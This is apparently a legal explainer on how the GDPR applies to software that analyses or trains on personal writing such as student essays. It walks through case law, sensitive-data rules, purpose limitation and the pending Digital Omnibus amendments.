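# Personal writing under the GDPR: purpose limitation, data minimisation and anonymisation in machine text analysis

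## Machine analysis of personal writing and the GDPR's basic rules

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's general law on personal data, which means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It has applied in every EU country since May 2018, and it also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It makes no exception for prose, so an essay, a forum post, an email, a chat message or a comment at the end of a survey can be personal data. The person the data relates to is called the data subject.

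Organisations now use software to process such writing samples in bulk. Some sort complaints or grade homework. Others assemble a training corpus, the collection of text from which a developer builds a machine-learning model. Often that model is a language model, which learns from text to predict and produce more of it. The GDPR does not prohibit any of this outright, but it attaches duties to each operation on personal data.

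### What software does with a writing sample

The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, a term that covers nearly anything a computer can do with data, from collecting it to deleting it. Storage counts as processing, so an essay kept for six years is being processed the whole time, even if nobody opens it.

Before analysis, software usually cleans the text. It removes duplicates and formatting code and splits the sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the program replaces with numbers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, describes similar steps for text that developers copy automatically from public web pages. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) treat extraction, cleaning, structuring and storing as processing operations, and the GDPR applies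 to them whenever the text includes personal data.

A classifier then puts a label on each sample. A mail service marks a message as spam, a survey firm marks a comment as angry, and a university might mark an essay as a B or its writer as likely to drop out. Classification uses personal data and can also create more, because a label on an identifiable student's work is new information about that student, even when the label is wrong.

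Many systems also turn text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning. In a simplified example with two numbers per text, a program gives an essay about a funeral the pair (0.9, 0.1), an essay about a divorce (0.8, 0.2) and an essay about bridge design (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The program multiplies the lists number by number, adds the products, and divides the total by the product of the lists' geometric lengths (each length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers). The funeral and divorce essays score about 0.99, and the funeral and bridge essays about 0.22. A search tool can use such scores to find essays on related subjects even when they share few words.

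The pair (0.9, 0.1) can be personal data even though nobody could recognise a student in it. Information is personal if it relates to a person who is identified or identifiable. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) add that the link to a person "need not be readily apparent and may require some processing to establish". An embedding of an essay, filed under a student number, is personal data for the university that knows whose number it is. An embedding with no student number attached is harder to classify, because its status depends on who could trace it back to a writer and by what means.

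To summarise an essay, a language model takes in the full text and generates a shorter one. Any names or illnesses mentioned in the essay may well appear in the summary. If the model runs on another company's servers, sending the essay there is itself processing.

In training, by contrast, the program reads a stretch of text, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, compares them with the actual next token, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across the whole corpus. A developer with only a few thousand essays would normally start from an existing language model and train it further on those essays alone, which is called fine-tuning. In either case, training on personal data counts as processing it. The finished model may also contain personal data, because models can memorise passages and reproduce them, which the EDPB lists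 among the added risks for individuals. Once the tool is in use, each new essay a student submits involves further processing.

Most corpora mix personal and impersonal text, and the EDPB holds that the GDPR applies to the personal part. That distinction is awkward to apply to prose, where a paragraph on monetary policy can end with a remark about the writer's father. An organisation that cannot tell personal from impersonal text will in practice have to handle the whole collection as personal data.

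### Controllers, processors and 3,000 essays

A university in an EU country might hold 3,000 student essays that it collected for marking, each filed with the student's name, number and mark. It might then receive three proposals: to train a feedback tool on the essays, to send them to an outside AI provider, and to publish them for research.

The students are data subjects. The university is the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, and it has most of the duties under the GDPR. If its own staff train the feedback tool on its own machines, no other party is involved.

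An outside provider's role depends on the facts of the arrangement. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. In one EDPB example, a retailer sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency, which analyses them for the retailer. The agency is a processor, and the records are personal data for both. In another, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to a research institute that sets its own purposes and takes no instructions. The institute is not a processor, and whether it holds personal data depends on its own ability to identify the patients.

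If the university's provider only drafts comments on the essays under written instructions, it is in the same position as the agency, and the essays are personal data in its hands even if it receives student numbers without names. The EDPB reasons that a controller could otherwise avoid its duties by outsourcing the work. A provider that also uses the essays to improve its own products becomes a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own. Calling it a "processor" in the contract would not change this, because the EDPB looks at what each party actually does. If the university and the provider planned a new model together and jointly decided which essays to use and why, they could be joint controllers.

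The university is responsible for its decision to publish the collection. A company that later downloads the collection and trains a model on it decides its own purposes and means, so it is a separate controller responsible for those decisions. The EDPB likewise considers that whoever compiled a scraped dataset is in principle not responsible for what a separate developer does with it. The comparison is limited because the EDPB's scraping guidelines cover private organisations that gather text from outside, not an organisation's use of its own data. However, the EDPB adds that an organisation's own data remains subject to data protection law, and the definitions of controller and processor are the same in both settings.

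Students are rarely controllers of their own essays under the GDPR, which exempts purely personal or household activity. A student who pastes a draft into a chatbot for private help therefore has no duties under the regulation, but the exemption does not cover the company that provides the chatbot.

### The Article 5 principles and the need for a legal basis

Article 5 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* sets out seven principles that govern all processing of personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, calls compliance with them the first step for any controller.

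- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal ground for what it does, must deal fairly with people and must tell them what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: it collects data for stated, legitimate purposes and does not reuse it in ways incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation: it handles only data that is adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
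- Accuracy: it keeps data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation: it keeps data in a form that identifies people no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it guards data against unauthorised access, loss and damage.
- Accountability: it must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the other six.

Authorities enforce these rules. In November 2026 the EDPB reported two sets of Italian fines. The telecoms company Wind Tre had to pay €1.7 million for security failures affecting over 365,000 customers, and Poste Italiane and Deutsche Bank had to pay a combined €81,000 for a lack of transparency.

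Accountability is particularly difficult to demonstrate for large bodies of text. The EDPB concedes that a developer who scrapes the web may struggle to determine what personal data the dataset contains and whom it concerns. It says that how such a developer can meet the principle is "not obvious", but insists that the developer must still do so. The university is better placed because it knows who wrote every essay, though it probably does not know who else appears in them.

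Every use of personal data must comply with the principles and also rest on at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The first is the data subject's consent. The others cover processing that is necessary for a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or a legitimate interest. Legitimate interest needs no consent, but the controller must show that the processing is necessary and weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. Having a legal basis does not excuse a breach of the principles. A university with valid consent from all 3,000 students would still break the law if it left their essays on an open server. Processing data about health, religion or the other sensitive subjects listed in Article 9 requires a justification in addition to the Article 6 basis.

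So the university must be able to name a legal basis for each of its three proposals. The rules on purpose limitation determine whether its basis for marking essays also covers any of these proposals.

### Who has the authority to interpret the rules

The regulation ranks first and applies directly in each member state, without the need for a national law. Where its wording is unclear, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gives the binding interpretation, usually after a national court refers a question to it during a case. National courts apply that interpretation and can award damages. National data protection authorities investigate complaints, order organisations to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Organisations can challenge these authorities' decisions in court.

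The EDPB, which operates alongside this hierarchy, describes itself in its work programme as an independent European body that issues guidelines, opinions and recommendations to promote a common understanding of the GDPR (EDPB, 2026). Its guidelines do not bind courts, but they matter in practice because the Board's members include the national authorities that investigate and fine controllers. A controller who ignores the guidelines should therefore expect a challenge from those authorities.

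Both July 2026 guidelines are consultation drafts, marked "Version 1.0", so they deserve less weight than final guidance. The EDPB took comments on the anonymisation draft from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and the scraping draft had the same closing date, according to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain*. By mid-November the Board had announced no final version of either. Its guidelines on scientific research, which bear on the university's third proposal, also went out as a draft in 2026, with comments due by 25 June, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. The Board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, from December 2024, is final.

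Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) notes in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the anonymisation draft takes account of the CJEU's judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. That judgment is binding whatever happens to the draft, but the Board could revise its own proposed technical criteria for testing anonymity in response to comments.

### The Digital Omnibus

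The regulation may change too. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend the GDPR and EU rules on cookies, data sharing and security incident reporting. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists among the proposed GDPR amendments a new definition of personal data and an explicit route for AI developers to rely on legitimate interest.

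The bill needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the Council's text has changed considerably. The Austrian Parliament's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* records a revised draft from February 2026, by which time the Council's presidency had dropped the new definition. France and Poland welcomed its removal in comments due by 18 March, which Table.Media published in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position also keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

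A companion bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, causes much confusion because it came in the same package and has almost the same name. It amends the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, and it moved much faster. The Council's and the Parliament's positions on it date from March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament approved the result in June (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the postponed AI Act deadlines have been in force since July (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

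| Stage | Digital Omnibus (GDPR and other data laws) | Digital Omnibus on AI (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 19 November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Council position | 21 October 2026 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament position | Expected February 2027 | 26 March 2026 |
| In force | Not yet law | July 2026 |

In March, Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* that Parliament was aiming to vote in February 2027, and Rudl gave the same month in October. Parliament, Council and Commission can begin negotiating a common text only after that vote, and Cornelißen warns that any line may still change until then. If the university acts on its three proposals this winter, the GDPR's existing wording will apply.

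## What a piece of writing reveals: personal and sensitive data

The university can easily identify the writers of its 3,000 essays. To be personal data, information must also relate to the person, and it is less obvious whether an essay on the French Revolution relates to the student who wrote it.

### When text relates to a person

Under CJEU case law, information relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The EDPB illustrates these links in its anonymisation draft mostly with records and objects. A medical record relates to the patient by content because it is about the patient. The value of a house relates to the owner by purpose if the tax office uses it to set the owner's taxes. Location data gathered from taxis to plan better routes relates to the drivers by effect if it also shows when they take breaks.

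The same links occur in prose. A reference letter relates to the applicant because it describes them. A customer's email about a late parcel is mainly about the parcel, but it relates to the courier if the company uses it to judge the courier's work. If a department collects course comments only to improve the reading list, but the comments also show the head of department which lecturer the students dislike, they relate to that lecturer by effect. For a link by effect, the EDPB requires a "concrete possibility" that the processing will lead to different treatment, so far-fetched consequences do not count.

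### Exam answers and examiners' comments: *Nowak*

The leading case on written work is the CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an open-book exam in finance and management accounting four times. He challenged the last result without success, and in May 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it contained no personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed and declined to investigate. Nowak lost in three Irish courts before the Supreme Court let the case proceed and referred the question to the CJEU.

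The Commissioner had argued that the examiner did not know whose script it was. The CJEU considered this irrelevant because the institute could match the candidate number to a name. It then found that the answers were linked to the candidate by their content, purpose and effect. Their content shows what the candidate knows and sometimes how he thinks, and a handwritten script also contains information about his handwriting. The institute collects the answers to evaluate him, and their use can decide whether he enters the profession. It made no difference that candidates could bring documents into the exam.

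The examiner's comments are also the candidate's personal data, because they record an assessment of his performance. They are the examiner's personal data too, and the Court accepted this overlap because one piece of information can relate to several people.

The Commissioner and the Irish government objected that classifying exam answers as personal data would give candidates rights to see and correct their scripts. The Court answered that this consequence could not affect the classification. If exam answers were not personal data, they would also fall outside the rules on security and lawful processing, and outside the authorities' supervision. The Court added that a candidate has a legitimate interest in being able to object if someone sends the answers to third parties or publishes them without permission, which are two of the three things the university proposes to do.

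A candidate can therefore obtain the answers and the comments on them. The exam questions are not the candidate's personal data, so the right of access does not cover them. Under the GDPR, handing over a copy must also not harm other people's rights, and national law may restrict access further. Irish law at the time, for instance, treated a request for exam results made before their publication as if it had been made on the publication date.

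The right to rectification gives a candidate much less than the Irish side feared. Whether data is accurate depends on the purpose of collecting it, and an exam script is meant to record what the candidate knew that day. A wrong answer accurately records a gap in knowledge, so the candidate cannot have it corrected. A student who wrote that the Bastille fell in 1798 has no right to make the university change the date in its archive copy, but might have a right to have the whole essay erased once nobody can challenge the mark. The CJEU gave three examples of real inaccuracy: the examining body mixes up two scripts, it loses some of the cover sheets so that the answers are incomplete, or a comment does not reflect what the examiner thought.

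The Court decided *Nowak* under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, but the definition of personal data is the same in all relevant respects. *YS and Others*, a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, shows a limit to that judgment. In that case, the Court held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not in itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant in the same document were. A text about someone's case can therefore include sentences that are not information about that person.

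### Opinions after *EDPS v SRB*

In *Nowak*, the CJEU contrasted an exam, which is meant to assess one individual, with a representative survey, which seeks information independent of the person answering. This allowed the argument that a comment typed at the end of a survey is not, in the legal sense, information about its author. The September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* left little room for that argument.

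The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for written comments. It passed some of these to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte. The SRB challenged the EDPS's decision before the EU's General Court, which upheld the challenge in part and annulled the decision. The court held that the EDPS should have examined the content, purpose and effect of the comments before concluding that they related to the people who wrote them.

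The CJEU held that this was wrong in law. Everyone in the case accepted that the comments expressed their authors' personal views. Because such views express a person's thinking, they are "necessarily closely linked" to that person, so no further examination was necessary. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* points out that the Court reads "personal data" the same way in that regulation and the GDPR. Whether Deloitte could identify the authors is a separate question under the law on pseudonymous text.

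Under the ruling, much everyday writing readily counts as personal data. The Law Society of Ireland's *CJEU ruling knock-on for subject-access requests* draws attention to work emails. An employee who asks for her data can now argue that an email giving her view of a merger relates to her, whatever its subject. The reasoning has less force where a text expresses no view. A table of laboratory readings or a translation of a set passage contains little of the writer's own thinking, so the older test of content, purpose and effect is still needed there. Marked coursework is personal data under that test too, because the university collected the work to evaluate the student.

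### One essay, three people

Suppose one of the 3,000 essays, by a student called Anna, describes how her family coped with her younger brother's epilepsy. Her lecturer has written in the margin that the account is moving but cites too little research.

The essay relates to Anna as its author. It contains her opinions and memories, and the university used it to grade her. Parts of it also relate to her brother by content, because they describe his seizures and treatment. He is probably identifiable even if Anna never names him, because the university knows who Anna is and she may have only one younger brother. The margin note relates to Anna, whose work it assesses, and to the lecturer, whose judgement it expresses.

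Anna can ask for the essay and the note, as Nowak could, even though the note also concerns the lecturer. Her brother can ask for the information the university holds about him, but not for everything Anna wrote about herself. He never dealt with the university, so he is the least likely of the three to ask, and it has no entry under his name that would lead anyone to the essay. Anna cannot consent for him merely because she is the author, though a parent might be able to if he is a child.

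The brother's epilepsy is health data. The essay may also reveal something about Anna's health, for example if she writes that she became depressed, or if the illness runs in families and a reader could infer her risk. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, count disease risk as health information. If the brother has died, the GDPR no longer protects this information as his, but the passage may still reveal something about his living relatives.

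### How far Article 9 reaches

Article 9 prohibits the processing of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers data on health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. The prohibition has ten exceptions, which include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public", but not legitimate interest.

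Anna's sentence "my brother has epilepsy" plainly falls under Article 9. Many sentences only let a reader deduce a sensitive fact, and the CJEU has ruled that these can count too. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) concerned the head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania who had refused to file a declaration of private interests. Lithuanian law required a state commission to publish parts of such declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can usually infer a person's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that publishing it amounted to processing special category data. It acknowledged that Article 9 uses "revealing" for some kinds of data and "concerning" for others, and that "concerning" suggests a more direct link. It still read both words broadly because the regulation aims to provide strong protection.

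A year later, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court dealt with Facebook's collection of data on users' visits to other websites and apps, some of them related to sensitive subjects. It held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect, concerns someone other than the user, or was not what the company was seeking. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

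### Is all free text sensitive?

Together, these rulings seem to make nearly any large body of prose special category data. People mention their church, their union meeting or their husband in passing. Software can infer traits that the writer never stated, and even a wrong inference counts as special category data. The controller's lack of interest in such facts is no defence. Under the mixed-dataset rule, a few sensitive sentences are enough to bring the entire corpus into the category.

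A large collection of essays is likely to contain sensitive data even if very few of the essays reveal any. Suppose only one essay in a thousand reveals a sensitive fact, and that essays are independent of each other. The chance that none of the university's 3,000 essays does so is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that it holds at least one that does. A web-scale corpus with millions of documents is almost certain to contain some.

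One reply is that Article 9 should depend on what the controller does with the text. The EDPB took roughly this position in its guidelines on the targeting of social media users, finalised in 2021. It considered that a platform does not fall under Article 9 merely because it holds large amounts of data from which it could infer sensitive traits, provided that it makes no such inferences and takes steps to prevent them. This approach is sensible for a collection of essays that nobody analyses for signs of religion or illness. But the guidelines predate both *OT* and *Meta*, and the approach is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement in *Meta* that the controller's aim does not matter.

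A better reply rests on the facts of those cases. In *OT*, sexual orientation could be inferred from a partner's name in one obvious step. In *Meta*, the users had visited sites about sensitive subjects. The Court did not say in either case that data "reveal" a fact when only an elaborate statistical analysis could guess at it, and the word loses its meaning if every text reveals everything. This reply has some force for the essay on the French Revolution. However, the Court has not required certainty either. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, although the customer might have been buying for someone else.

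Others object that if every email archive were special category data, ordinary office work would need an Article 9 exception and the word "special" would mean little. That is a fair objection to put to a legislature, and the Commission did consider narrowing the rule. A draft of the Digital Omnibus that leaked in early November 2025 would have confined much of Article 9 to data that reveals sensitive facts directly, but the Commission dropped the idea from the published proposal.

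The mixed-dataset rule applies only to data that the controller cannot separate when collecting it. A university that can set aside Anna's essay before training can avoid the rule, which Facebook could not do with a continuous stream of browsing data. The most defensible position is therefore that a given essay may well contain no special category data, but that anyone who holds thousands of unread essays should assume that some do. The university would need to screen the essays before any of the three uses, or find an exception that covers every person they describe. Explicit consent from the students would not be enough, because it would not cover Anna's brother.

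### Sensitive text that nobody meant to collect

The EDPB gives limited leeway to developers who scrape the web, since they cannot screen everything in advance. It draws on *GC and Others* (2019), in which four people wanted Google to remove links from search results for their names. The linked pages covered subjects such as religion, politics and a criminal conviction. The CJEU held that search engines are not exempt from Article 9, but that its prohibition binds an operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google's duty arose from listing a page under a person's name. It had to check the listing when that person asked, but did not have to check the whole web beforehand.

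The EDPB considers that this reasoning "can be relevant" to AI training, and stresses that it creates no general exemption. In its scraping draft it sets four conditions:

- The processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant respects.
- The controller processes sensitive data only incidentally and residually, meaning that it has no intention of doing so but some slips through despite precautions.
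- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and how far, the data includes sensitive items, and so to prevent their collection.
- The controller takes measures within its powers to stop sensitive data from spreading.

Before collection, the developer must set precise criteria, filter out sensitive data and avoid sites that structurally contain it, such as social networks mainly for minors. Afterwards it must delete any sensitive data that got through as soon as it finds it, and also when a data subject makes a plausible request. It must test the model's resistance to attacks that extract training data, filter and monitor the model's outputs in use, and be able to prove that all these measures work. The search engine in *GC* could largely wait for a complaint, but a developer who did so would not satisfy the EDPB.

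In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a more lenient view, refusing a consumer group's request for an interim order against Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The posts would inevitably contain sensitive facts about third parties. Drawing on *GC*, the court reasoned that the prohibition would apply to such facts only once the person concerned asked for their removal. This was a summary ruling, and the CJEU has the last word on whether a model developer resembles a search engine. One weakness of the comparison is that a search engine can remove a link in seconds, whereas the EDPB notes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

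The draft addresses scraping by private organisations, so it does not cover the university. Even if it did, the university would have trouble using this route. Unlike an organisation that comes across Anna's essay while indexing the web, the university set the assignment, knows the author and has already paid someone to read the text. Rereading all 3,000 essays at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, which is tedious but far from impossible.

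### The exception in the Digital Omnibus

The Commission wants to settle the matter by legislation. According to a February 2026 note from the Council of the EU, the Commission's proposal would add an exception to Article 9(2), as point (k), for developing and operating AI where the controller does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains. A new paragraph 5 would set the conditions. A developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any it found in its datasets or model. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

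This resembles the EDPB's approach without the search-engine comparison. It would also give developers an express exception instead of an argument from case law. The member states narrowed the exception during 2026. An April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confined it to incidental and residual processing. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a draft that excluded data collected through prompts, the text that users type into an AI system. Under that draft, a controller who could erase sensitive data only by, for example, re-engineering the model would instead have to protect the data against any further processing.

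Governments disagreed about the result. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that a special exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Denmark, by contrast, found it hard to see any real simplification left for AI after the changes to Article 9 and the removal of Article 88c, the proposed rule on legitimate interest (Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)*, June 2026).

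These drafts do not reliably show the details of the text that the governments approved on 21 October 2026 (document 14756/26). The privacy group noyb reports in *AI* (2026) that this text again contains a rule on legitimate interest, now numbered 88bis, so the AI provisions changed substantially between June and October. Anyone planning to use the sensitive-data exception should check Article 9 in the October document.

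Under the Commission's wording, the exception might help the university train its feedback tool if sensitive passages remained after a serious attempt to remove them. It would be much harder to rely on for a nursing course that asks students to write about their own illnesses, because the university requests the sensitive content. If the prompt exclusion were kept, the exception would not apply to essays that students later typed into the finished tool. Nor would the exception cover publishing the essays as a research collection, since publication is neither the development nor the operation of an AI system.

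### Writing style and typing rhythm as biometric data

The style of a text may be sensitive as well as its content. In stylometry, the measurement of writing style, a program can count how often a student uses "however", how long the sentences are and where the commas fall, and store the results as a profile. If that profile were biometric data under Article 9, the university would need an exception to use it, even for essays on bridge design.

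Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as data that result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person, as facial images and fingerprint data do. Article 9 adds a fourth condition, that the controller processes the data for the purpose of uniquely identifying someone.

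A style profile clearly results from technical processing. Whether style is a behavioural characteristic is debatable. Much of it is habit that writers do not notice, and the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, listed handwritten signatures, keystrokes and a particular way of speaking as behavioural biometrics in a 2007 opinion. But unlike a fingerprint, style changes with the genre, the editor and now the AI writing assistant. Unique identification is harder to establish. A profile that identifies the right author among 20 classmates may fail among 20 million people, and the definition does not set a group size.

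The purpose requirement settles many practical cases even while these questions remain open. If the feedback tool measures sentence length to show Anna that her sentences are too long, it is not identifying anyone, and Article 9's biometric rule does not apply. If the university compares a new essay with her earlier ones to check that she wrote it, its purpose is to confirm her identity from her style. This use brings a text profile closest to biometric data, and a cautious university would treat the profile as biometric until a court decides. In both cases, a profile filed under Anna's name is at least ordinary personal data.

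Typing rhythm is easier to classify. A program can record how long a person holds down each key and how long they take to press the next. These timings come from the movement of the hands, and banks and online exam services can use them to check who is at the keyboard. Timings used this way fit the GDPR definition much more clearly than word counts do. The finished essay doesn't contain them, so the university would have them only if students wrote in an online editor that logged their keystrokes.

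The European Commission made the same distinction in its February 2025 guidelines on practices that the AI Act prohibits. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission considers that the ban covers a system that infers emotion from the way someone types, but not one that infers emotion from written text to determine the tone of an article, because such text is not biometric data. The AI Act's definition of biometric data is also wider than the GDPR's because it does not require unique identification, so text that falls outside it is harder to fit into the GDPR's definition. But the Commission's example concerns the tone of a text, not the recognition of its author, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

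The university's tool could therefore label Anna's essay "sad" without breaching the emotion ban, but it could not use her typing rhythm to infer that she was frustrated. The GDPR still applies to the label, and a label such as "signs of depression" would be health data under Article 9.

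## Purpose limitation: when text collected for one use may serve another

The university collected its 3,000 essays to mark them. Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR restricts what else it may do with them, and this applies equally to an essay on bridge design and Anna's essay on epilepsy. The purposes of collection must be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and any reuse must be compatible with them.

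### Purpose and legal basis

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually called *Digi*, the CJEU gave separate meanings to the requirements that purposes be "specified", "explicit" and "legitimate". "Specified" means that a controller must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and "explicit" means that it must state them clearly. "Legitimate" means that the purposes must ensure, among other things, that the processing is lawful under Article 6.

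The stated purpose "to assess students' work and award marks" would be specific enough under the GDPR, but "educational purposes" would probably be too vague, since it covers nearly anything a university does. In a 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party gave "future research" and "improving users' experience" as examples of wording that is usually too vague without more detail.

A purpose is the reason for processing data, while a legal basis is the ground in Article 6 that permits it. A public university might mark essays as a task in the public interest, and a private college might mark them under its contract with the student, but both would have the same purpose. One legal basis can also support many purposes, so the public university cannot treat everything it does in the public interest as a single purpose.

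The distinction matters for reuse because recital 50 provides that a compatible reuse needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. The EDPB takes a stricter view in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft from April. It warns against confusing compatibility with lawfulness and expects the controller to check that the original basis suits the new use. Public or legitimate interest often will, but consent often won't, because a person who agreed to one use has not agreed to another. The draft concerns research, but *Digi* supports the same view more generally, because the Court treated the Article 5 principles and the Article 6 conditions as separate requirements.

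### The forgotten test database: *Digi*

Digi is one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. In April 2018, after a server fault, it copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. By its own account, it forgot to delete the copy. On 23 September 2019, an "ethical hacker", someone who looks for security holes to report them, told Digi that he had accessed its data on around 322,000 people and sent it one line of the test database as proof. Digi fixed the hole, offered him a reward and had him sign a confidentiality agreement. It deleted the test database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority on 25 September.

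The authority found that Digi had kept the copy for nearly 18 months without any purpose and fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority considered that the failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach. Digi challenged the decision, and the Budapest High Court asked the CJEU whether and for how long a company may store lawfully collected data in a second database.

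On the first point, the CJEU was fairly generous to Digi. Anything a controller does with data after collecting it is "further processing", including copying it from one database to another, but compatibility becomes an issue only if the new purpose differs from the original one. Digi argued that the purpose was the same, since the copy kept customers' data accessible until the errors were fixed. The authority argued that testing was a separate purpose. The Court assessed the copy as a tool for testing and correcting errors. It left the final decision on compatibility to the Hungarian court, but strongly hinted that the purposes were compatible. Errors in a subscriber database can disrupt the service customers pay for, so the tests had a specific link to their contracts, and such use would not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. The file contained no indication that the data was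 sensitive, that the copying itself had harmed anyone, or that safeguards were missing.

Digi did much worse on the second point, storage limitation. That principle allowed it to keep the copy only as long as it was needed for the tests. The Court dismissed as irrelevant the explanation that Digi had left the copy there by oversight.

The university would begin further processing as soon as it copied the essays from its marking system into a training folder, even before any training began. If training were a compatible purpose, the university could keep the copy on that basis only while it was still needed for training.

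### The five factors, applied to the feedback tool

The compatibility test does not apply if the data subjects consent to the new use, or if an EU or national law that meets certain conditions provides for it. Otherwise the controller must weigh the five factors listed in Article 6(4). The list is open-ended, and the article gives no factor a fixed weight.

The first factor is the link between the two purposes. Marking and training are clearly connected, because the tool would learn to write feedback like the marker's. But the CJEU said in *Digi* that the factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link", and a shared subject may not be enough. Digi ran its tests for the benefit of the customers whose data it had copied, whereas Anna already has her mark, and a tool trained on her essay will mostly help later students. The link is closer if the tool supports the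 course she is still taking, and much weaker if the university plans to license it to other universities.

The controller must also consider the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned. Students have to hand in essays to pass. They expect a lecturer to read their work, and perhaps a second marker to read it and software to check it for plagiarism. A student who submitted an essay in 2019 is very unlikely to have expected the university to train a language model on it. The GDPR requires the university to tell students about the new purpose before it uses their essays for it, but a notice sent in 2026 does not change what students expected when they submitted their essays in 2019.

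The nature of the data matters under Article 6(4), which specifically mentions special category data and data on criminal convictions. Anna's essay raises a great deal of concern here, while the essay on the French Revolution raises little. The tool might also need the marks and the examiners' comments to learn what good feedback looks like, and many students would mind sharing a harsh comment more than sharing the essay itself. The university can assess the 3,000 essays in separate groups and leave out courses that ask students to write about themselves.

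The possible consequences depend on what the tool does. If it only comments on drafts, it will barely affect the students who wrote the training essays. The consequences for them could be serious if the model repeated a sentence about Anna's brother to one of her classmates, or if the university later used it to predict who will drop out. The article refers to "possible" consequences, so the university has to consider these even if nobody plans them.

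The final factor is safeguards, for which Article 6(4) gives encryption and pseudonymisation as examples. The university could remove names and student numbers, train the model on its own machines, test it for leaked passages and delete the training copy afterwards. The CJEU considers safeguards in both the original and the new processing, so having kept the essays on an open shared drive would weaken the university's case. Safeguards can make bad consequences less likely, but they don't create a link between unrelated purposes.

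The university therefore has a reasonable case for a modest tool for the same department, trained on conventional academic essays without names. Its case for a commercial product is poor, and using personal essays is hard to justify for either. Even the modest tool carries some legal risk, because *Digi* concerned repairing a service that customers already used, and building a new one is a larger step.

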